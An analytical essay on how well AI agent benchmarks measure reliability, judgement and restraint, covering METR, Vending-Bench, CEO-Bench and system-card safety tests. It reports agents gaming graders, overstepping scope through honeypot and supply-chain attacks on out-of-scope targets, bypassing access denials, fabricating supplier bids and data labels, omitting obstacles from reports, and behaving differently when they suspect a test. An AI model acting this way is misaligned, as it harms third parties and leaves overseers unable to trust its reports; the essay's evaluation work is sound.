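Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have gamed the grader. Several people then review those runs and decide how to score them.

In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring, 71 hours under an intermediate one, and over 270 hours under the most lenient. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

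Strict scoring makes the most sense for someone who wants to hand over work, because an agent that fools the grader hasn't done the job. It may underestimate the agent's ability, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been available. But the 270-hour value is far beyond the longest task in the suite, which is under 30 hours, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

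### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. The agent never has to coordinate with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few tasks. The last difference is especially important for reliability. An agent can notice an error in a forgiving task and try something else, but in real work it can't take back a sent email or restore a deleted database that has no backup.

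Being able to complete a day's programming is surely relevant to whether AI will replace a large share of knowledge workers, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence on that question. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests. In its comparison on 18 open-source issues, for example, none of the patches that passed the tests was ready to merge.

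The November update adds similar evidence. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Length isn't always a good guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. The type of task made a bigger difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

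From figures like these, the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He says that extrapolating METR's chart to newer models gives horizons 33 and 41 times higher, though METR did not measure those horizons. Some of the gap is probably due to how task time is measured, because an insider can do in minutes what takes METR's newcomers hours. Naam puts that effect at up to a factor of ten, which would still leave a gap of three or four times.

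### The case for the measure

Despite these problems, time horizons can compare models of very different ability, which most benchmarks can't. A typical benchmark stops distinguishing models once they score near the maximum, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same scale as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. The scale also has a meaning outside the test, because most people have some idea of what a two-hour task is like.

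The trend is much more certain than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but an error that grows with task length could. For example, the trend could be wrong if METR's fastest people tended to work on the hardest tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

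Forecasts based on this measure can also be wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

METR states a success rate for every time horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% standard doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right that 50% is far too low for handing over work. But agents with longer 50% horizons usually also do better on shorter tasks, so the measure carries some information about reliability.

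### How much reliability a longer horizon buys

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour, so METR's curve predicted a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks. A year later, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its predicted success rate on one-hour tasks was slightly over 80%. The 50% horizon had grown twelvefold, but the predicted failure rate on one-hour tasks had fallen only from 50% to just under 20%.

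How quickly the remaining failures disappear as the 50% horizon grows depends on the same choice of curve that changes the estimate of the 99% horizon. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks of a certain length and has a constant failure rate, its 50% horizon would have to grow about tenfold for it to succeed on 99% of them. On a logistic curve as shallow as the one through Claude Opus 4.5's two values, the horizon would have to grow about sixtyfold.

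If horizons keep doubling every four months, the wait is 14 months in one case and two years in the other. Both figures assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve, and that the company's tasks are as well defined and forgiving as METR's. If the agent's remaining failures are blunders unrelated to task length, the wait could be much longer, because a model can extend its horizon by solving harder tasks without making fewer mistakes on easy ones.

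## How much do benchmarks leave the agent to decide for itself?

A longer task doesn't necessarily leave more to the agent's judgement. METR's longest tasks take people more than 20 hours, but they come with clear instructions and a definite way to succeed. In most jobs, somebody has to work out those instructions first. The golf club's reservation guide from GDPval shows what an agent would have to do to direct a whole job itself:

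- *Choose what to work on.* Someone at the club had to notice that the concierge team needed a guide and decide that it was worth making.
- *Settle an unclear request.* A manager might just ask for something about hale club bookings. Someone then has to work out who will read it and what it should cover.
- *Plan.* The writer decides how to order the steps and where each screenshot goes.
- *Carry on over a long period.* Writing the guide takes hours, but running the reservations desk takes months, and a mistake in March may only cause trouble in June.
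- *Check the work.* The writer opens the finished PDF and compares it with the source files.
- *Ask or stop.* If the source files disagree, the writer should ask which is right. If the club is about to replace its software, the writer should stop.

GDPval's brief does the first two steps for the agent, and its format rules out asking.

### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues sort agents by the user's role while the agent works. Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

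| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan and divide the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user which areas to explore and what the user prefers. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent makes nearly all the decisions, and turns to the user only for passwords, sign-off or help with a blocker. |
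| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can only watch the logs or switch it off. |

The levels classify how a developer has set up an agent to run, not how capable it is. An agent that only does calculations could be at level 5 if it ran all day without supervision. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to help companies judge how strictly to govern the agents they build.

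*Defining AI Agents* describes another scale, by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI gets more capable. The "consultant" is the AI in this scale but the user in Feng's, so calling an agent "level 3" means little unless the scale is clear.

Most benchmarks run agents at Feng's level 5, because no user is present. But Feng's levels cover only the user's involvement during the work, so an agent still counts as level 5 even if the user has already made many of the decisions in a detailed brief.

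Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a set success rate, a standby user gives it increasing help, starting with approving and rejecting its actions and then giving advice, until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. A business could use this level to estimate roughly how much of an employee's attention an agent would need, which it can't do from a success rate. The method conflicts somewhat with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability, though, because a better model would need less help and therefore get a higher level.

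### What each test supplies

Three other designs leave more decisions to the agent than the benchmarks in earlier sections do. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine, and in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), they run a simulated software company. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers.

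In the table, "test" means that the benchmark has already made the decision, and "agent" means that the agent has to make it.

| Benchmark | Choosing the work | Settling the request | Planning | Length | Checking | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Test | Test | Agent | Mostly under an hour of human work | Agent | No |
| τ-bench | Test | Agent | Agent, within a policy | One conversation | Agent | Yes, the customer |
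| GDPval | Test | Test | Agent | About 7 hours of human work | Agent | No |
| APEX-Agents | Test | Test, but the agent finds the files | Agent | About 2 hours of human work | Agent | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Test | Test | Agent | About 29 hours of human work | Agent, later with an AI critic | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Agent, within a set goal | Test | Agent | A simulated year | Agent | No user to ask |
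| CEO-Bench | Agent, within a set goal | Test | Agent | 500 simulated days | Agent | No user to ask |
| Research case studies | Agent, within a set question | Partly agent | Agent | Six days of running time | Agent, with AI reviewers | AI reviewers |

Agents have to plan and check their work on all of these tests, so a high score is some evidence that they can. The evidence is only indirect, because an agent can also pass by getting the work right the first time without checking it.

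Most benchmarks settle the first two steps for the agent. Brand and Burnham point out that people at work often go back and forth to find out what someone wants, and that benchmark tasks are cut off from a company's policies and strategy. They would expect employees to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking if agents did well on such tasks. Benchmarks either supply most of those steps or leave them unmeasured.

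### Shorter briefs on GDPval

To test GPT-5 with less guidance, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's briefs to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the output. GPT-5 had to work these out for itself, and human experts graded the results.

GPT-5 did worse, and the researchers say it struggled in particular to figure out the missing context. They used an earlier version of the public tasks, so the results aren't comparable with GDPval's main scores.

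The experiment suggests that GPT-5 succeeded partly because the full brief included decisions the model would otherwise have had to make. It is less clear how much of the decline was due to poor judgement. A good agent can find some data by reading through the files, but it can't work out that a client wants a one-page summary if that isn't in the files. A professional would ask the client, which GPT-5 couldn't do. GPT-5's work was also compared with that of a professional who had presumably worked from the full brief. The experiment covers only GPT-5, and newer models may be better at working out missing details.

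### Whether agents ask, and whether it helps

Pu and colleagues built *LHAW* (2026) to test whether agents notice missing information. They start with a well-specified task from an existing benchmark and sort the pieces of information they could remove into goals, constraints, inputs and context. In the golf club's brief, for example, the need for the guide to work in print would be a constraint, and the file of screenshots would be an input. They rate how critical each piece is, remove some pieces to create new versions of the task, and test those versions by experiment.

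*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, reports that models used very different strategies for asking them on 285 underspecified tasks. It also reports that, across research of this kind, agents do worse when information is missing, and letting them ask recovers part of the loss.

The recovery is only partial, so besides having a way to ask, an agent has to recognise what is missing, ask about it and use the answer. Claude Opus 4.6's results on CAR-bench also suggest that agents are much less dependable when a request is ambiguous.

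*LHAW* treats each question as having a downside, and an agent that interrupts its user every few minutes won't save much time. A useful test therefore has to penalise unnecessary questions as well as bad guesses, or an agent could get full marks by asking about everything.

### A vending machine that has to keep running

Each job in Vending-Bench is easy, so the benchmark isolates the difficulty of keeping a vending machine business running over time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders stock by email and has a second agent fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. The agent sees only the most recent part of its history, so it has to keep notes.

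A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which counts its cash, the money in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once, for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
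| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet had by far the highest average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. A difference of one run could easily be luck, but someone choosing a model by its average wouldn't know that Sonnet had failed to make money in two runs.

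The figures for the worst runs also make some failures look mild. Sonnet's lowest result was only $24 below its starting balance, yet in at least one run it sold nothing. An agent that gives up early loses little apart from the daily fee.

In its shortest run, Sonnet acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, so it couldn't stock the machine. It then mistook the rule about unpaid fees for a rule about days without sales, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between breakdowns like this and when a model's memory filled up.

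The simulation gave Sonnet no way to close the business. Whenever a model stopped using its tools, it received an automatic reminder to keep going. Sonnet was wrong to give up, but an agent that correctly judged its business hopeless would have received the same reminder.

Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since made a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

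Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in the vending test, as Futurism reported in February 2026. Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 earned this running alone and made about $7,000 in a separate contest with two rival agents. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, so the record is about 18% of that.

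Newer models don't always do better. In May 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high and often left the vending machine mostly empty. Yet Opus 4.8 had the top score on FrontierCode the following month, so coding ability is apparently a weak predictor of whether a model will spot a dishonest supplier.

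Andon Labs found no deceptive behaviour by Opus 4.8, but TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Money gained this way raises the bank balance just as honest profit does.

### A software company with a million dollars

CEO-Bench involves many more decisions. The agent runs a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, using 34 tools and a database with 19 tables. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from evidence such as cancellations and social media posts. Competitors improve and the economy changes during the run, so a strategy that works early may stop working.

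The scaffold clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The score is the company's cash on the last day. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Final cash in best run | Average days survived |
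|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,000 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 | 401 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | $0 | 136 |

Only the first three models ever finished with more money than they started with. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

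The cash figures are for each model's best run, so they are closer to pass@3 than to an average. That makes them a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a model with a company. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Fable 5 on this measure, but its companies in the other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. If those runs count as zero, Sol's average is about $3.8 million.

All the runs used the same random seed, which keeps many of the simulator's chance events the same. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the agents' own decisions. But with only one seed, the results may not hold in a different simulated market.

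The three models that never went bankrupt, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, lost more than 60% of their starting money even in their best runs. Their consistency in avoiding bankruptcy would therefore be of little value to a business.

A fixed set of rules with no language model made $15.8 million, more than any of the agents. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues tried many configurations of the rules and reported the best, whereas each agent had to learn about the market as it went. The result shows that a simple strategy can work in this simulator, but not that an ordinary manager would have found it.

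Sol's most successful company had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8's lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation. Because only cash on the last day counts, a company can score well with no customers. Fable 5 still had customers in the final week and kept revising its plan until late in the run. A buyer might value Fable 5's company far more than Sol's, even though the two had similar cash balances.

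The scaffold also made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own minimal scaffold, and Sol did worse in Codex than in the minimal scaffold. Both agents took far fewer actions per simulated day in the commercial scaffolds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the commercial scaffolds' instructions focus too much on software engineering, but they couldn't fully inspect the instructions.

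In a 50-day version, no model finished with more money than it started with. This suggests that the simulation's length isn't the only difficulty, although 50 days may be too short for a new company to recover its early spending.

### Research questions with no metric to improve

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that mostly involves deciding what to do. They took two questions from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model has changed. The papers' own authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

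Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for graphics processors. It handled almost all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one bug in the scaffold. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

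The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful ones existed.

Most of the problems came from the agents' decisions about what to pursue and when to give up. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, inconclusive experiments, and neither changed direction much after that. Both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

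The agents also had good reason to know that their papers were weak. Their own reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For instance, both the human reviewer and the agent's final self-review noted that the persona traits were hand-picked. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They were much better at finding flaws than at knowing what to do about them. Even their ability to find flaws is uncertain, because reviews that reject every paper would also have been right about these two.

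Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. There is also no human comparison, and a good researcher with only six days might have failed too, since the original authors had spent months on their questions. But lack of time doesn't explain why the agents abandoned ideas so early.

The researchers also helped the agents by giving them an extra day after they submitted drafts and asking them to rewrite nearly unreadable papers. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the original scaffold probably wasn't the main cause.

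### Can a test grade work without a fixed brief?

A benchmark designer could reply that fair scoring requires a fixed brief. If two agents choose different goals, it is hard to say which did better, and a grader who doesn't know what the client wanted can't judge whether the client got it. Agents' Last Exam mostly avoids open-ended projects for this reason.

Designers do have to specify part of the task, but not all of it. Vending-Bench and CEO-Bench fix the final measure and let the agent choose how to pursue it. This makes grading easy and objective. But the measure then becomes the whole task, so an agent can score well by running down its customer base before the last day.

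A final balance also reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes in its survey of business simulations. Some newer simulations therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent with a reference strategy that runs the same company under the same economic conditions, which helps separate good management from a favourable market. Most of the eight agents tested had negative average returns.

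*LHAW* instead removes part of an existing brief. Its designers know what is missing, so they can grade both the agent's questions and its final work. But this method only tests gaps that have a definite answer. A real client may not have decided yet, in which case the most useful thing the agent can do might be to explain the options.

Experts can judge work that is more open than either of these, but this takes much more effort. Each shadow evaluation needs an unpublished paper, willing authors and days of reviewing, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. Testing an agent in a real business can also leave a small sample. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The customers were real, but a single run can't show how much the result would vary if the trial were repeated.

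Stopping should be easier to test than most of these steps. A designer could include some tasks that are impossible with the information and tools available, and count it as a success if the agent says so. An agent that always delivers something would then lose marks, whereas most current benchmarks don't penalize guessing.

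## Do benchmarks show whether an agent stays within its instructions?

Suppose a shop requires a clerk to approve any refund above $100, and it owes a customer a $140 refund. The database ends up the same whether or not the agent asks the clerk, so a grader that checks only the final state gives full marks either way. τ-bench's grader also gives full marks when an agent skips the customer's confirmation. An agent that ignores its limits may even have a higher success rate, because it has more ways to finish a task.

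OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case from simulated coding work. A user asked GPT-6 Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. The application denied Astra access, and Astra tried to get around the restriction without asking the user. If the workaround succeeded, a grader that only counted the users in the workspace would have passed Astra.

A test can catch such breaches only if it records what the agent does along the way and its designers decide what the agent is allowed to touch. The Princeton study did this on a small scale by using GPT-4o to check airline conversations for broken rules. Some newer tests also create situations where breaking a limit would help the agent finish its task.

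### Tests that count breaches

OpenAI built one of these tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent proves it has broken into a target by retrieving hidden text called a flag. OpenAI put a second, easier flag in a nearby service that the agent wasn't authorised to attack, a kind of bait that security researchers call a *honeypot*.

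In its launch post, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, so the 48% figure may come from a different setting. Neither model had its production safeguards on.

Astra also solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. This rate is low because OpenAI chose extremely difficult or impossible problems. An agent that gave up immediately would have no breaches on this test, so a breach rate is more informative when reported with the success rate on the same tasks.

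The system card includes several other tests of whether the models respect limits.

| Test | What counts as a breach | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | A substantial attack on the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Refused action | Retrying or bypassing after an automated reviewer says no | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Looking for a way around an access error or policy notice | 64% | 19% |
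| Workplace tasks | An unauthorised purchase, data leak or similar outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Simulated coding work | Behaviour a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Some of these breaches are much worse than others. The warnings test mostly covers low-stakes situations, and a resourceful employee who got an access error might also look for another way to do the job. OpenAI wants its models to stop in all these cases, but Sol's 64% doesn't mean that it did something harmful that often.

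The workplace tasks use applications such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task can be completed safely. When OpenAI added a written policy on when to get the user's approval, Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%. A large share of Sol's bad outcomes apparently occurred because it had no instructions on when to get approval.

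For the last test, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them with simulated tools. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour. It flagged serious misbehaviour on 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, a difference too large to be due to chance. Astra's rate is about one task in 1,600, so a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would still get around six with serious misbehaviour.

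### The opposite ranking in AISI's simulation

The UK's AISI tested Astra before its release and got a very different result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes agents attacking software that other people's systems depend on, when they had only been asked to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything the agents interacted with, so no real system was at risk.

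Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests.

| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope target | A service planted beside the assigned problem | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
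| Environment | A security exercise with planted services | Responses written by other language models |
| What the main result counts | Substantial attacks | Completed attacks |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards | Off | Classifiers off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% to 55% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Part of the reversal could be due to skill. An agent has to be willing and able to complete an attack, and Astra is better at hacking, with a 42.4% success rate on ExploitGym to Sol's 30.3%. If both models tried equally often, Astra would probably complete more attacks. But skill can't easily explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra generally engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than Sol.

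The two tests also involve different limits. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, though it says it didn't build honeypot exercises to prepare the model for this test. Astra may have learned to leave a test's own infrastructure alone, but not outside projects. The honeypot test has only two planted services, so it can't show how broadly Astra applies what it learned.

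The wording of the instructions also matters. In early results that AISI shared for the system card, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This is encouraging for a company that can list exactly what its agent may access. But most users will leave something out, and an agent that treats every omission as permission could do a lot of damage.

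Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, while the older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did, Help Net Security reports. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person answering those requests could have stopped some of the attacks. But according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless.

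Neither result, therefore, measures an agent's general restraint. Someone planning to give an agent access to customer accounts would learn more from the workplace tasks than from either test, and most from a test that used their own software and permissions.

### Incidents on real systems

Agents under evaluation also acted on real outside systems in 2026, as in the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI challenge. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation or on telling users accurately what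 it had done.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Customers normally use models with such safeguards on, so they should expect fewer breaches than these tests found. Evaluators switch safeguards off to see what a model attempts when nothing blocks it, which is useful to know because safeguards can fail.

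### What zero breaches can rule out

Serious breaches should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. The calculation that showed METR would need 299 straight passes to confirm a 99% success rate applies to breaches too. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of a breach on each of $n$ independent runs, the highest rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

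If an agent completes 300 runs without breaching its instructions, its true breach rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, that would be 100 breaches daily. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a breach.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of one of its simulated research tasks. At that rate, Apollo would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification if it had done only 300 runs.

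The 3/n rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every breach. If a monitoring model catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles, so the breach rate could be as high as 2% even after 300 runs with no detected breach. The limit applies only to the kind of situation tested. OpenAI accepts that Astra's 0% doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

Tests designed to provoke breaches partly solve this problem, because an agent that would misbehave once in 10,000 ordinary tasks may misbehave much more often on nearly impossible ones. But the rate measured in these tests doesn't estimate how often the agent would breach its limits in ordinary work. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks are better for estimating that, since they come from real use.

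### Agents that recognise a test

More runs won't help if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so written suspicions don't explain its advantage. This check would miss cases where a model recognised a test without writing about it.

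Apollo found such signs much more often, in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence either way. Transformer raises the concern that Astra might pretend to be well behaved to pass.

Recognising a test could also make an agent behave worse than it would in real use. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognised that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real systems. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its results.

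It would be wrong, however, to dismiss the result on those grounds.

According to OpenAI, models from other developers took out-of-scope actions in earlier incidents after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated. If an agent treats any simulated system as open to attack, its safety depends on how reliably it distinguishes simulated systems from real ones.

### The case that restraint has improved

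OpenAI argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol because it did better on a wide range of tests, including several that the company built after training had finished, so Astra couldn't have been trained on them. But the size of the improvement varies a lot. The breach rate fell to zero on the honeypot test, which OpenAI modelled on a known incident, but only by about half in the simulated coding work, which is closest to what customers do. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol in that simulation.

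OpenAI also compared its models with Anthropic's on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Bad outcomes occurred in 2.4% of cases for Astra, 22.0% for Sol, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 9.5% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI has an interest in showing Astra ahead, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a competitor's progress, so the drop between the two Claude models is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's agents have also improved on this kind of task.

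Outside evaluations provide some support for a general improvement from Sol to Astra. Apollo's rate for Astra was 0.17%, compared with 36 falsified runs out of 100 for Sol, although Apollo is cautious about what the low rate means. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in material such as web pages could divert an agent into harmful actions. With 15 attempts per scenario, its estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol. AISI also found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to. The supply-chain result is the main independent evidence against a general improvement, and it is hard to dismiss because agents had already caused real incidents in similar situations.

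Newer versions don't necessarily show more restraint either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to passages of the November system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such omissions make an agent harder to supervise, because a user who isn't told that something blocked the work has no reason to check how the agent got past it.

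## Do benchmark scores predict how agents perform in real use?

If benchmark scores predict real performance, agents with higher scores should get more real work right and need less correction. A company could test this by randomly assigning incoming tasks to agents with different scores, then recording how often each agent's work was usable and how long people spent fixing it. The evidence so far is less direct and comes from experiments that compare work done with and without AI, from software companies' records, and from the agents' developers.

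### Why daily use hides failures

Suppose the refund shop has used Agent A, which always fails on split-card refunds, for a few months. The staff have learned to handle those refunds themselves, so A's record now shows no failures, although A hasn't improved. If the shop instead uses Agent B, which fails one request in ten at random, and a clerk catches nine out of ten mistakes, errors reach customers on only 1% of requests. Both records look good, but they don't show how either agent would perform without the staff.

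Comparisons between agents can also be misleading when people give them different tasks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex faster than those from other agents. One explanation it offers is that programmers give Codex simpler, better-defined tasks. Merging also isn't always a sign of quality. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

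METR (2026) says in a May post about surveys that usage data is plentiful and wide-ranging, but often distorted by selection and hard to interpret. Random assignment can solve part of this problem.

### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

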